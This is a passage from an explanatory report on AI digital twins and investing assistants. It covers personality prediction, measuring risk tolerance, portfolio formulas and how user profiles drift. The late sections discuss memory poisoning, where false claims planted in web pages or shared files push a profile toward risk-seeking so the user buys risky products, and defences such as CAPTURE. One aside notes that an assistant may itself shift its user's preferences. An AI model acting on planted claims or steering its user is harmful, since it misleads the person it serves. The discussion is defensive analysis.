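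An ordinary assistant often has only those remarks. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2026) came closer to this situation by giving models people's Facebook posts and having the models fill in a personality questionnaire as those people. GPT-4, Gemma, Llama 3.1 and Mistral did not consistently do better with the posts than without them, and longer collections of posts did not reliably reduce the error. Predictions were best for people who scored near the middle of each trait, and often stayed near the middle for people at the extremes. These models are old by the standards of late 2026, so newer ones may extract more from the same posts. Still, the result suggests that a long chat history does not guarantee an accurate portrait of the person.

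*SYN-DIGITS* (Fan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does better by using twins indirectly. Many twins answer a new question and a set of older ones, and a statistical model learns to predict their new answers from their older ones. The researchers then apply that model to real people's answers to the older questions. If the twins' answers show that dislike of debt tends to go with avoiding share funds, for example, Ana's own answer about debt helps predict what she thinks of share funds. This can work even if her twin's answers are far from hers, as long as the relationship between the questions holds for people too.

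On film ratings, this raised the correlation from 0.349 to 0.516, compared with 0.406 when the model was given the same human ratings in its prompt. On Twin-2K-500, Fan and colleagues improved all thirteen kinds of twin they tried. The highest correlation was 0.299, for a fine-tuned model that had scored 0.058 without the method. That is a large relative improvement, but a correlation of 0.3 still leaves most of the differences between people unexplained. The method works best for a provider with answers from many customers, and a single user could not apply it to her own data alone.

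### When a few meetings beat unlimited clones

Twins can also search for a business partner, a home or a spouse on a user's behalf, and can consider far more candidates than the user could meet. Liang (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Clones*, asks whether this larger pool makes up for the twins' errors. In the model, each person is a point in a space with k dimensions, one for each trait. The searcher is at the centre of a ball of radius 1, everyone else is at a random point inside it, and the searcher wants the closest possible match.

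She can meet m people, see exactly how close each one is to her, and choose the closest, or she can join a platform that compares clones. Each clone is a person's true point plus random noise on every trait. The platform pairs her with the person whose clone is closest to her own clone.

With a single trait, the best match from m meetings is at an average distance of 1/(m + 1), which approaches zero as m grows. The platform's average distance cannot approach zero however many clones it searches, because two noisy clones can coincide when the people behind them differ. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, 17 meetings beat an unlimited number of clones. Liang proves that some finite number of meetings does so for any number of traits. Her main theorem is that two meetings are enough when there are enough traits. In a simulation with a noise variance of 0.05 per trait, two meetings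 beat a search over 10,000 clones once there were about 150 traits.

Nearly all the volume of a many-dimensional ball lies close to its surface, so almost everyone is about equally far from the centre. The expected distance to one random person is k/(k + 1), where k is the number of dimensions. Meeting a second person and choosing the closer one reduces this by k/((2k + 1)(k + 1)), or roughly 1/(2k). The platform's advantage over a random choice shrinks faster than 1/k, so once k is large enough, choosing the closer of two people gives a better match than the platform does.

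The advantage is very small, though. With 150 traits, the expected distance is 0.993 after one meeting and 0.990 after two. The theorem compares two poor ways of searching and does not imply that two meetings will produce a good match.

Much of the result depends on how the noise scales. Because the ball always has a radius of 1, people differ less on each trait as the number of traits grows. At 150 traits, the variance between people is about 0.007 per trait, while the noise in the simulation stays at 0.05, more than seven times as large. A clone that noisy contains very little information about its person. Suppose instead that the noise variance were always a fixed fraction c of the variance between people. As k grew, the expected distance to a perfect clone match would then approach the square root of 2c whenever c was below one half. With c at one eighth, that distance is 0.5, and an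 unlimited search easily beats two meetings. (Finding a perfect match among that many traits could take an impossibly large pool of candidates.)

The theorem also assumes that people judge compatibility perfectly when they meet, but employers sometimes hire the wrong person after a good interview. Liang acknowledges that the result depends on there being many traits that all matter and do not predict one another. That may be true of choosing a spouse, but Ana's choice of fund depends mostly on a few features, such as its charges, its risk and how soon she can withdraw money, so an automated search should work well if her profile is right.

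The milder result, that errors limit the value of searching, applies more widely. If Ana's profile is set to 60 percent in shares when she would want 40, an assistant that compares 10,000 funds instead of 100 will only find a fund closer to 60 percent.

### From predicting answers to acting

A good survey score is some evidence that a twin's profile contains relevant information and that the model can use it. That might justify letting the assistant suggest which newspaper to read or which questions to raise with a financial adviser. It is much weaker evidence for letting the assistant place a trade, since the twins that did best on the survey in Park and colleagues' study had no advantage in predicting the same people's choices with real money.

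Survey scores also weight all errors equally. Being one point off about a luxury handbag lowers a twin's accuracy as much as being one point off about selling shares, but the second mistake could cost Ana thousands of dollars. A twin that acts repeatedly is also more likely to make an error that matters. If a twin matched its user on 73 percent of decisions and its errors were independent, it would match four decisions in a row only 28 percent of the time.

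An accurate prediction of what someone would approve is not permission. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement* (2026) treats the answers of survey twins as predictions, not as human observations, and the same distinction applies to consent. If an assistant predicts a 90 percent chance that Ana would approve a sale, she has still not approved it. A high predicted chance of approval is a poor reason not to ask her when asking is easy.

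A more relevant test would compare the trades a twin proposes with those its user chooses after seeing the same information. It would measure errors in dollars and compare the twin with a simple alternative, such as leaving the portfolio alone. It would also need to follow users through a market fall, because people who described their risk tolerance as moderate may react differently when they are losing money.

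## Measuring and modelling a person's tolerance for risk

Ana's profile describes her as a "moderate" risk-taker. Before an assistant can invest for her, it has to turn that word into a number, such as the percentage of her money to hold in stocks. Economists have a standard formula for this, but it requires measuring how much she dislikes risk, and the available methods often give different results.

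### Questionnaires, lotteries and real portfolios

The usual way to measure a person's risk tolerance is to ask them questions. *Investor risk profiles of large language models* (Cho, Bae and Kim, 2026) summarises a seven-question form from Charles Schwab, an American broker. Two questions cover how long the customer will invest and how quickly they will then spend the money. The other five cover investment knowledge, willingness to take risks, investments owned now or in the past, the reaction to a loss, and acceptable combinations of risk and return. Those five answers produce a risk tolerance score, so someone who takes a course on investing can get a higher score without becoming more willing to take risks. The form has no question about whether the customer has an income.

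Economists often prefer to watch people choose, ideally with real money at stake. A researcher might offer a choice between a sure amount and a coin toss that pays $20 or nothing, then vary the sure amount until the person switches. The certainty equivalent is the sure amount that the person finds as good as the coin toss. The coin toss pays $10 on average, so someone with a certainty equivalent of $8 is risk-averse.

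An assistant with access to Ana's accounts could also estimate her risk tolerance from what she already owns. In *Personalized Robo-Advising*, Capponi, Ólafsson and Zariphopoulou (2019) sketch how a firm might do this with brokerage records. They assume that each investor holds the portfolio that best suits their attitude to risk, so each mix of stocks and safe assets corresponds to one level of risk aversion. This is a strong assumption, because Ana may hold her portfolio out of habit or because somebody recommended it.

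### How far the measures agree

In *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017) gave 39 measures of risk-taking to 1,507 adults aged 20 to 36 in Basel and Berlin. The average correlation between self-reports and behavioural tasks was 0.06, even though seven of the eight tasks paid real money. The average correlation among the tasks themselves was 0.08. When the researchers ranked everyone on each task and averaged the ranks, the result was almost identical to random ranking. For comparison, *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability* cites 0.5 as the lowest acceptable correlation between two measures of the same thing. *The risk elicitation puzzle* (Pedroni, Frey and colleagues, 2017) questions the common practice of relying on a single task, because people's measured preferences change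 considerably with the method.

A much larger analysis, *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025), reached a similar conclusion. It pooled 358 measures from surveys that questioned 579,114 people repeatedly. The average correlation between two measures was 0.17, and between measures of different kinds it was about 0.1 or less.

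| Kind of measure | Example | Average correlation with others of its kind | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated attitude | "Are you generally a person who is willing to take risks?" | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| Reported behaviour | How often someone drank alcohol last week | 0.21 | 0.60 |
| Behavioural task | Choosing between lotteries | 0.20 | 0.25 |

Reliability here is the share of the differences between people that is not random error. Investment tasks did slightly better than other behavioural tasks, at 0.33, but about two-thirds of the differences between people were still random error. This error does not seem to be the main reason the measures disagree, because differences in reliability explained less than 1 percent of the variation in how well pairs of measures agreed. It mattered much more whether both measures were of the same kind and concerned the same area of life, so a questionnaire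 and a lottery probably measure partly different things.

People may still have a stable underlying attitude to risk. Frey and colleagues calculated a general factor, a single score for what the 39 measures have in common, much as psychologists do for intelligence. It came mainly from what people said about themselves, but it also carried over to real activities such as smoking. According to *Brain–Behavior Associations for Risk Taking Depend on the Measures Used*, which draws on the same data, the factor's reliability over six months was 0.85 among the 109 people who returned for a second session. Bagaïni and colleagues also found that measures with several questions were considerably more reliable than single questions.

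This is a reasonable case for using a long questionnaire rather than a single lottery or the word "moderate" in a chat. But a repeatable answer can still be wrong. Bagaïni and colleagues point out that few studies test whether these measures predict real outcomes, and they say future work should include outcomes such as stock portfolios.

### Turning risk aversion into a portfolio

Economists use the risk-aversion coefficient, γ (gamma), to express how much a person dislikes uncertainty. Most robo-advisers, according to Capponi and colleagues, choose portfolios by mean-variance analysis, which scores a portfolio by its expected return minus a penalty for risk:

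score = expected return - (γ/2) × variance

Variance is the square of volatility, the standard deviation of the return. Someone with a γ of zero cares only about the average return, and a higher γ means a larger penalty for the same uncertainty.

Suppose Ana divides her money between a stock fund and a safe account. The fund has an expected return of μ and a volatility of σ, and the account pays r. If she puts a fraction w of her money in stocks, the score is

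r + w(μ - r) - (γ/2)w²σ²

The reward for holding stocks grows in proportion to w, but the penalty grows with its square. A small holding therefore improves the score, and a large enough one makes it worse. The best fraction is where the slope is zero:

w = (μ - r)/(γσ²)

If stocks return 5 percentage points more per year than the safe account and have a volatility of 18 percent, then σ² is 0.0324. With a γ of 3, w is 0.05/(3 × 0.0324), or about 51 percent. Doubling γ to 6 halves w to about 26 percent.

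Suppose Ana's γ was 3 in January and rose to 6 when she left her job in June.

| | Old profile (γ = 3) | Present preference (γ = 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage in stocks | 51 | 26 |
| Amount in stocks | $25,700 | $12,900 |
| Loss if stocks fall by 30 percent | $7,700 | $3,900 |

The assistant can also run the formula backwards to estimate γ from a portfolio. If Ana holds 51 percent in stocks and expects them to beat the safe account by 5 points, her γ is 3. If she expects them to beat it by 8 points, the same portfolio implies a γ of 4.8. As with her choices between funds, the assistant cannot separate her tolerance for risk from her opinion of the market using her holdings alone.

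### What a wrong γ costs

Because the score is a quadratic function of w, the cost of holding the wrong amount of stocks is half of γσ² times the square of the error in w, using the person's true γ. For Ana this is 0.5 × 6 × 0.0324 × 0.257², or about 0.64 percent of her money a year, which is about $320 on $50,000.

The $320 would not show up as a loss on her statement, because the old portfolio holds more stocks and in an average year would earn about $640 more than the new one. But with a γ of 6, the extra risk is as bad for her as losing about $960 a year for certain. The difference of $320 is the most she should be willing to pay each year to have the mistake corrected.

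At a γ of 6, the right portfolio is worth $320 a year more to her than leaving all her money in the safe account. The outdated portfolio is worth no more to her than the safe account, so using it costs her the whole benefit of investing in stocks. The opposite mistake, using a γ of 6 when her true γ is 3, would leave her with too little in stocks and cost her less, about $160 a year.

The formula behind these figures treats μ and σ as known, but nobody knows how well stocks will do over the next few years. If they beat the safe account by 2.5 points instead of 5, the best stock holding halves, just as it would if γ doubled. An assistant could understand Ana perfectly and still choose badly because its forecast of the market was wrong.

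The formula also covers a single period, ignores taxes and trading costs, and treats all risk as variance, although real markets may crash more often than a bell curve predicts. It assumes that a rich and a poor investor with the same γ should hold the same percentage in stocks. Capponi and colleagues think the evidence mostly supports this assumption, but they cite studies that reject it.

The formula also extends to many periods and to a γ that changes over time. The best strategy then depends on how the client tends to react to the market. A client who becomes more cautious after losses should usually hold less in stocks from the start, because she will hold more in stocks after a good month and less after a bad one, which makes her final wealth more uncertain.

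### Why risk capacity needs its own limit

Nothing in the formula represents Ana's salary or rent, so it cannot account for her risk capacity.

Suppose Ana is starting a business and needs $2,500 a month for the next 18 months, or $45,000 in all. She can then afford to lose $5,000. For her to withstand a 30 percent fall in stocks, the assistant can put at most $16,700 in them, or 33 percent of her money. The old portfolio exceeds that limit, while the one for a γ of 6 stays within it. The limit does not depend on γ. If Ana felt bold about her new life and her γ fell to 2, the formula would put 77 percent of her money in stocks even though she would still need the $45,000.

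An assistant could instead build the limit into γ by raising γ to about 4.6, which gives the same 33 percent. This would work until Ana's mood or circumstances changed. If she mentioned feeling confident, the assistant might lower γ and invest money she needs for rent. If she found a new job, her capacity would rise even though her temperament had stayed the same. It is safer to store tolerance and capacity separately and apply whichever is stricter.

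Capacity is also easier to observe. Capponi and colleagues mention that robo-advisers had begun to accept customers' pay as direct deposits and pay their bills automatically. A firm with that data could see that Ana's salary stopped in June without asking her how she feels about risk.

### How often an adviser should ask

A client's attitude to risk can change, so a robo-adviser may be working from old information between contacts with the client. But Capponi and colleagues use a model to show that constant contact can make the adviser less accurate, because each contact also brings in the client's mood about the market.

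The client's true risk aversion, γ, has three components. One changes with age and another with the state of the economy, and the adviser can track both without asking. The third reflects personal circumstances, such as a change in income, and the adviser learns about it only at the next contact. At that contact, the client understates her risk aversion if stocks have done better than expected since the last conversation and overstates it if they have done worse.

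Let φ be the number of months between contacts, p the monthly chance of a personal change, s the typical size of that change, β the strength of the client's reaction to the market, and σ the market's monthly volatility. The adviser's average error is then approximately

√(2/π) × [(1 - q) × βσ/√φ + q × √(β²σ²/φ + s²)], where q = p(φ - 1)/2

The term q is roughly the chance that the client's circumstances have changed since the last contact, and it rises with φ. The term βσ/√φ is the distortion from the client's mood. It falls as φ rises, because good and bad months average out over a longer period.

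The paper's examples use an annual volatility of 20 percent, a 5 percent monthly chance of a personal change, an s of 0.64 (a typical change roughly doubles or halves γ) and, in one case, a β of 4. With these values, the formula gives an average error in the client's risk tolerance of 18 percent if the adviser asks every month, 12 percent if it asks every four months, and 18 percent if it asks once a year. For someone with 51 percent in stocks, a 12 percent error is about six percentage points. If the client reacted twice as strongly to the market, the best interval would be about seven months.

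Some firms already discouraged customers from changing their risk scores often. Wealthfront, a robo-adviser, allowed one change a month and encouraged customers who attempted more than three in a year to find another investment manager.

Waiting helps in this model because it assumes that the client reacts to the average return since the last contact. If Ana instead reacts mostly to last week's news, she will be just as biased after six months as after one. If the strength of her reaction to the market were known, the adviser could correct her answer instead of asking less often. Capponi and colleagues also interpret the bias as the client overriding the adviser's portfolio, and in that case the correction would not help.

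A fixed schedule would also serve Ana poorly in June. The general version of the model allows contacts prompted by events in the client's life, such as leaving a job. Contacts prompted by market movements are riskier, because they come when the client's mood is most extreme. This risk is especially high with a chat assistant, because Ana can open it on the day of a crash and tell it to sell.

Capponi and colleagues also consider whether an adviser should follow a client's sincere wishes when doing so lowers her returns. People tend to become more risk-averse in recessions, when stocks have historically offered a better return for their risk. In a ten-year simulation, a client who kept 60 percent in stocks throughout earned an average of 6.1 percent a year, while one who cut her share to 42 percent in recessions earned 5.3 percent. They recommend encouraging clients to keep a steady mix. The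 simulation assumes that stocks return 13.7 percent a year in recessions and 8.1 percent otherwise, and that everyone can tell when a recession has begun. The advice may also be wrong for a client who has just lost her job in a recession, because her capacity for risk has shrunk along with her tolerance.

The paper's conclusions about contact come from mathematics and numerical examples, without data from real clients.

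### Language models' own attitudes to risk

If a user's profile contains nothing about risk, the assistant's choices may reflect the default risk tolerance of its underlying language model. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) measured this default in nine models in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, using the kind of lottery choice that economists give to people. The study had no human participants.

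In one test, models chose between a gamble that paid 20 tokens of imaginary money or nothing and a sure amount that varied from 5 to 15 tokens. Choosing purely on the average payout produces a certainty equivalent of about 9.5 on the researchers' scale. OpenAI's full-size models rose from 7.6 with GPT-4.1 to 9.5 with GPT-5.6, which is almost exactly risk-neutral. Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that newer models simply calculate the gamble's average payout and pick whichever is larger, that or the sure amount. Older models were also closer to neutral when they saw all the sure amounts together or explained their reasoning first, both of which make that calculation easier.

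Larger sums made the leading models more cautious. The researchers offered gambles that paid either half or one and a half times their average value, with averages from $10 to $10 million. Claude Sonnet 5 would give up about 10 percent of the average value for a guaranteed payment at $10, and 24 percent at $10 million. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash went from about 5 percent to 15 percent, and GPT-5.6 Sol went from zero to 8 percent.

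The mean-variance formula converts these percentages into γ. If the gamble is a person's entire wealth, the share they would give up for certainty is γ/8. Claude Sonnet 5's 24 percent corresponds to a γ of about 1.9, and the 15 percent of the next two models to 1.2. Both values are well below Ana's 3, let alone 6. With the market figures above, even a γ of 1.9 would put 80 percent of her money in stocks.

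As with people, a model's answer to a lottery may be a poor guide to how it will invest, because its choices depend on context. In a more realistic scenario, where the model managed a teachers' pension fund and had to choose between a steady return and an even chance of a high or a low one, Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash were all strongly risk-averse. In a sample answer, Opus 5 cited the beneficiaries' limited ability to absorb a loss, which is an argument about capacity for risk. However, a model's explanation may not reflect what caused its choice.

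Five of the nine models also changed their choices depending on who would benefit, and each was at least as cautious for a human as for itself or another AI. When choosing for a human, Kimi K3 had a certainty equivalent of 7.8 tokens and Opus 5 had 8.0, while GPT-5.6 Sol stayed at 9.5. The prompt didn't describe a particular person, so the extra caution came from a general idea of what people want. If Ana's profile were empty, her choice of AI provider could therefore affect how much risk she takes.

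Opus 5 was also less predictable. Its certainty equivalent varied with a standard deviation of 0.31 tokens when the researchers repeated the same question, compared with 0.03 or less for the other three models in that test. Presenting the sure amounts together instead of separately shifted it by 1.5 tokens. (The paper's text calls Opus 5 the most stable of the four, but its figures measure variation, so they show the opposite.)

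### Giving a model an investor's profile

A profile should replace the model's default attitude to risk with the user's. Researchers have tested whether models respond to such profiles, but the studies below used invented investors or preferences. They can therefore show that a model changes its behaviour in the expected direction, but not that it matches any real person.

Cho and colleagues gave the Schwab questionnaire 100 times to each of three 2024 models: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1. Without a profile, GPT-4o was the most risk-tolerant, with an average score of 25, while the other two scored about 20. When the prompt began "Suppose you are a risk-averse individual", the scores fell to between 9 and 11, and with "risk-seeking" instead, they rose to between 34 and 39.

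The models also inferred things that the prompt did not state. Scores were between 7 and 13 for someone with "below average wealth", compared with about 30 for someone with "above average wealth". A poorer investor often has less capacity for risk, but the models treated this as lower tolerance. Instructions about risk also affected other answers. Gemini gave the risk-seeking investor a much shorter time horizon than the risk-averse one, while GPT-4o gave the risk-seeking investor a longer one.

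Liu, Yang and Tam (2025), in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, asked two small open models to judge or imitate 400 personas written by another language model. Llama 3 8B classified 94.5 percent of the women and 24.5 percent of the men as risk-averse. Liu and colleagues count this as a success because earlier research found that women are more risk-averse on average. But a difference in averages does not justify giving nearly every woman the same label, and an assistant that did so would be stereotyping Ana.

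The same model put $5.11 of every $10 in stocks for the women and $6.33 for the men. When it chose between lotteries, the difference disappeared. A persona's apparent attitude to risk therefore depended on how it was measured, as it does for people. Liu and colleagues propose further training to make a model's answers fit each persona better. This could reinforce the stereotype, because they take each persona's correct attitude from the kind of classification that labelled nearly all the women risk-averse.

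Making a model more or less cautious is easier than setting its risk aversion to a precise level. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, tested six small open models on a 13-question scale that financial planners use with clients. All six scored in the average range by default. Cautious prompts lowered their scores and aggressive prompts raised them, but by very different amounts. For example, an aggressive prompt raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score from 23 to 45, but raised the score of a version without instruction training only from 27 to 38. An instruction such as "invest like a moderate risk-taker" could therefore produce different portfolios on different models.

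Wang and colleagues found that further training on example choices was the most reliable way to set a model's attitude to risk. They generated the examples from a mathematical formula with a chosen level of risk aversion, so they could check whether the model had learned it. For a real user, they suggest calibrating the formula with a survey. The trained model would then reproduce any errors in the survey's estimate of that user's risk aversion.

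## How the profile falls out of date or takes in false entries

Even a perfect measurement of Ana's risk tolerance in January would only describe her as she was then. Profile drift is a growing gap between the profile and the person's present preferences. It can happen because Ana changes while her profile stays the same, or because the assistant adds something to the profile that was never true of her.

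### Four causes of a mismatch

Suppose that in July Ana's assistant reads a sentence saying she now wants only safe investments, which contradicts the entry "moderate". Her preference may really have changed, or she may have written the sentence after a bad week in the markets and feel differently by Friday. She may have meant only the money she has set aside for rent. The claim may also be false, because she was joking or because someone else wrote the document it came from. *CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026), a study of how assistants should update their memories, points out that explanations like these can look identical to an assistant that sees only the sentence.

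| Cause | Example | Right correction |
|---|---|---|
| The person changes | Ana has become more cautious since June | Replace the old entry |
| A passing wish becomes a lasting entry | She wanted to hold only cash for one nervous week | Let the wish lapse and keep the old entry |
| A preference from one setting spreads to another | Her caution about rent money governs her retirement savings | Keep both entries and limit each to its setting |
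| A false claim enters memory | The profile records a joke, or a stranger's sentence, as her preference | Delete the claim and check what else came from the same source |

Replacing "moderate" is right in the first case and wrong in the other three. An assistant therefore needs to know why the new statement disagrees with the old one. (It may also have caused the change itself, by influencing its user.)

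Ana's actual situation is harder, because she has made no new statement. Her assistant has only the news of her resignation to go on.

### How often preferences shift after an event

In *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) tracked 160 people for 13 weeks to find out how often life events are followed by changes in what people like. In seven surveys about two weeks apart, participants rated 52 everyday preferences, such as spicy food or competitive environments, on a seven-point scale. They also described a new experience they had planned for the next two weeks, chose six preferences it might affect, and rated those. In the next survey, they reported whether the event had happened and rated the same six again. The study collected 83,024 ratings.

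The researchers counted an event as changing someone's preferences if two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points. Of the 470 events with complete ratings that had happened or were under way, 17.5 percent met this test, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 13.2 to 21.9. The ratings that moved changed by 3.6 points on average, more than half the width of the scale. The share of events that meet the test depends heavily on the threshold, rising to 46 percent with a minimum move of two points and falling to 7 percent with four.

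These figures do not show that the events caused the shifts. The paper does not report a comparison with participants whose plans fell through, which would have helped to separate the effect of an event from ordinary inconsistency in people's answers. Participants also chose preferences they expected the event to affect. Nearly all of them were under 40, 80 percent were single, and 87 percent worked in data annotation or AI training. Someone with a mortgage and children might react differently to the same event.

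The survey included a category called "Risk & Novelty", but the paper gives no separate result for it, even in its appendices. The 17.5 percent is therefore not the chance that leaving a job changes a person's risk tolerance. Li and colleagues have released the ratings, so other researchers could analyze that category separately.

If the study's results are taken at face value, an assistant that rewrote several preferences after every event would be wrong far more often than right, while one that never rewrote several at once would miss a large shift after roughly one event in six.

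### Whether a model can infer the change

Li and colleagues used these results to build a test for language models. Software simulated 360 users, each with six months of conversations averaging about 4,300 turns. Occasionally, a life event changed several related preferences at once. The user mentioned the event but did not say which preferences had changed, although later conversations sometimes reflected the new ones.

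In one example, a simulated restaurant owner going through a breakup finds comfort in stories. After several events that autumn, including a fire at her restaurant, she comes to prefer step-by-step plans instead. When she asks for a confidence boost before a radio debate, the model has to choose among five replies, including a three-step plan and a story of the kind she used to like.

The benchmark has 4,245 such questions, of which 59 percent concern a preference that has changed. The best of the 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8 percent correctly, and ten models scored below the 20 percent expected from guessing. The scores are low partly because Li and colleagues gave 45,006 candidate questions to five models without the full history and kept only those that all five got wrong. This removed questions that a model could answer from common sense, but it also removed many easy ones.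 When the researchers kept questions that at least three of the five models had missed, the best score rose to 73.7 percent. Because the users are synthetic and the questions were selected this way, the scores do not estimate how often an assistant misjudges a real person.

Comparing changed with unchanged preferences is more informative, and the difference is small. The models averaged 25.1 percent on changed preferences and 27.9 percent on unchanged ones. If their errors had been spread evenly over the four wrong replies, 25 percent would have landed on the outdated one. The average was 29.2 percent, and all 25 models exceeded 25 percent. But the excess came almost entirely from questions that OpenAI's o3 had written, where the rate was 38.2 percent. For the questions from Gemini 3 Flash, which made up more than half of the benchmark, it was 24.6 percent.

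In other versions of the test, the old preference accounted for a larger share of the errors, at 54 percent under the looser filter and 48 percent when the user had expressed the preference within the past two weeks. The last result suggests that long histories are not the only difficulty.

A smaller experiment examined what the models were missing. For 200 questions, the researchers removed everything except the conversations that bore on the preference, which cut the typical input from 117,000 tokens to 5,300. This did not help two of the newest models. GPT-6 Astra scored 27.0 percent, compared with 28.5 with the full history, and Gemini 4 Argon scored 58.0 percent, compared with 63.5. The researchers then added one sentence in which the user stated the change outright. Astra's accuracy rose by 22 points and Argon's by 11. (An irrelevant sentence about clearing out an email inbox also raised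 Argon's score by almost 5 points, so part of its gain may be chance.)

The models could therefore read the relevant conversations and still fail to work out what followed from them. People found that step easier. Three annotators saw a user's old preference, the conversation about the event and five possible new values, and the majority picked the intended value in 52 of 60 cases. The models' task was harder, however, because they had to judge whole replies.

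In HorizonBench, each event leads to one correct new preference, but Ana's resignation fits more than one. Even a model with a perfect score on the test would have to treat its conclusion about her as a guess.

Better search did not solve the problem either. The researchers tried keyword search, two kinds of search by meaning, and using only the latest ten turns. All four methods lowered the accuracy of all five models tested. Keyword search found the conversation about the life event in 18.5 percent of cases, no better than a random selection of the same size. The user describes the event without naming the preference, so the conversation may not resemble the later question. Astra and Argon also did worse when they answered from their own notes on the relevant conversations than when they read the conversations themselves, even though they had been instructed to note any changed preferences.

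### Keeping what is still true and replacing what is not

An assistant could avoid outdated entries by always accepting the latest thing it heard, but one careless remark could then erase a preference Ana has held for years. Requiring a lot of evidence before any change would protect her lasting preferences but make the assistant respond too slowly when they changed. *DynamicMem* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows how this conflict arises in practice.

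Their benchmark simulates 15 months in the lives of ten people across 16 apps, such as email, shopping and fitness. The simulated people rarely state their preferences, so a memory system has to infer them from scattered actions. The researchers tested five systems at the end of each quarter, with separate scores for remembering facts that had stayed the same and for updating facts that had just changed.

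A system called A-Mem was the best at remembering habits. Each time a habit recurs, A-Mem adds a linked note confirming it, so its scores on unchanged habits rose by 5.7 points between the second and fifth tests. Over the same period, its score on newly changed preferences fell from 89 to 39 percent. Xie and colleagues attribute this fall to A-Mem merging new statements into existing notes, which blurs old and new preferences together as material accumulates.

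HippoRAG2 instead stores each new statement beside the old one. It averaged 68 percent on changed preferences, compared with 56 to 59 percent for the other four systems. Its score also fell, however, from 88 to 63 percent. Keeping both versions preserves a record of the change, but the model must then identify which one is current.

Merging can also erase a preference that never changed. One simulated user preferred in-depth technical papers and webinars, but only a single email showed this. A system called SimpleMem answered correctly at the first three tests. By the fourth, accumulating records about workshops and cooking had pushed the email out of the top search results, and by the fifth the system described only a taste for hands-on learning. Ana's risk preference is vulnerable in the same way, because she stated it once and talks about other things every day.

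The benchmark contains only 383 changes, divided among three kinds of fact and several quarters, so some of these scores are based on few cases. The explanations for the scores are also the researchers' interpretations, which they did not test by changing one part of a system at a time.

Xie and colleagues trace more than 93 percent of the failures they classified to what the memory supplied, not to the model that wrote the answer. Supplying the right conversations did not help in HorizonBench, but its questions often give less evidence of a change. In DynamicMem, a change leaves a record of purchases, messages and bookings that a good memory can find. In more than half of the 200 HorizonBench questions above, the life event was the only evidence of the change, and the model had to infer the rest. Ana's profile could fail either way. Her assistant could miss the transfers if she has started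 moving money into savings, or fail to infer that her resignation matters if she has only mentioned it.

The problem also arises when assistants take actions rather than answer questions. *VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on ordering deliveries, booking restaurants and arranging travel for 56 invented users whose preferences appeared, changed and disappeared between tasks. One user liked fruit tea in general, then decided that only the watermelon flavour was still refreshing. Some preferences, such as wanting light meals during an illness, ended without the user saying so. The histories also included one-off choices that didn't reflect a lasting preference.

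Claude Opus 4.6 did best, completing 50 percent of the tasks with the full history, 45 percent with a memory it wrote itself and 43 percent with a searchable store of past records. Self-written memory lowered the scores of all six top-scoring configurations but slightly raised those of many weaker ones. Scores also tended to fall over each user's series of tasks, and fell further with memory. Chen and colleagues conclude that each update loses some information and that early mistakes carry over into later tasks. They did not score retention and replacement separately, so their results are consistent with the trade-off in DynamicMem but do not confirm it.

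Even when the researchers gave the agents the correct preferences for each task, the best family of models completed only 53 percent of the tasks.

### False entries and the limit on simple filters

An assistant reads web pages, shared files and the output of other software as well as its user's messages, and a sentence from any of these could end up in the profile. Someone who wants Ana to buy a risky product would benefit if her profile said that she enjoys risk. An obvious defence is to accept only claims that come from a trusted source or arrive at a plausible time. Hossain and colleagues prove a limit on how well such a filter can work:

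F + R ≥ 1 - δ

F is the share of false claims that the filter accepts, and R is the share of genuine changes that it rejects. The term δ (delta) measures how distinguishable false claims and genuine changes are, given the information the filter uses. It is 0 if they look identical and 1 if the filter could always tell them apart.

δ is the largest gap that any rule can achieve between the share of genuine changes it accepts and the share of false claims it accepts. For a filter that rejects a share R of genuine changes and accepts a share F of false claims, this gap is (1 - R) - F, which cannot exceed δ. Rearranging this gives the bound.

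If δ is 0.3, for example, a filter that accepts 20 percent of false claims must reject at least 50 percent of genuine changes. To reject only 10 percent of genuine changes, it would have to accept at least 60 percent of false claims.

A filter may have to reject more genuine changes than the bound requires. Suppose it can check only whether a claim came from the user's own messages, as 70 percent of genuine changes and 40 percent of false claims do. The gap is 30 points, so δ is again 0.3. If the filter accepts every claim from the user's messages, it accepts 40 percent of false claims and rejects 30 percent of genuine changes, which meets the bound exactly. To halve the false claims it accepts to 20 percent, it would have to reject half of the claims from the user's messages at random, and it would then reject 65 percent of genuine changes.

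Hossain and colleagues apply the bound to filters that use only the source of a claim and the time since the contradicted entry was last confirmed. They assume an attacker who makes false claims resemble genuine changes as closely as possible, which makes δ small. A filter that uses more information may do better, because extra information can raise δ but never lower it. For example, a filter that also considered Ana's earlier statements might detect that a sudden enthusiasm for risk doesn't fit anything else she has said.

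### What CAPTURE achieved

CAPTURE is also the name of the system that Hossain and colleagues built to use this extra information. When a new claim arrives, the system can keep the old entry, add a new one, limit an entry to one setting, revise it, quarantine the claim or ask the user. The researchers compared it with simpler memory systems on 480 synthetic episodes.

| Memory | Genuine changes followed | False claims that succeeded | Jokes, typos and weak hints taken as changes |
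|---|---|---|---|
| Favours recent entries | 85.7% | 51.6% | 41.2% |
| Accepts only the user's own messages | 74.1% | 20.0% | 19.6% |
| Replaces an old entry with any newer one that contradicts it | 81.5% | 34.8% | 24.1% |
| Simpler model with the same training labels | 82.1% | 15.9% | 12.4% |
| CAPTURE | 83.5% | 11.5% | 8.9% |

Of the two simplest filters, the one that follows more genuine changes also lets in more false claims, as the theory suggests. The percentages come from different sets of episodes, so they should not be used in the formula. CAPTURE did better on both measures than the filter that trusts only the user, largely because it caught more of the false claims that arrived through the user's own messages. Most of its advantage came from training on labelled examples of genuine and false changes, as the simpler model's results in the table show.

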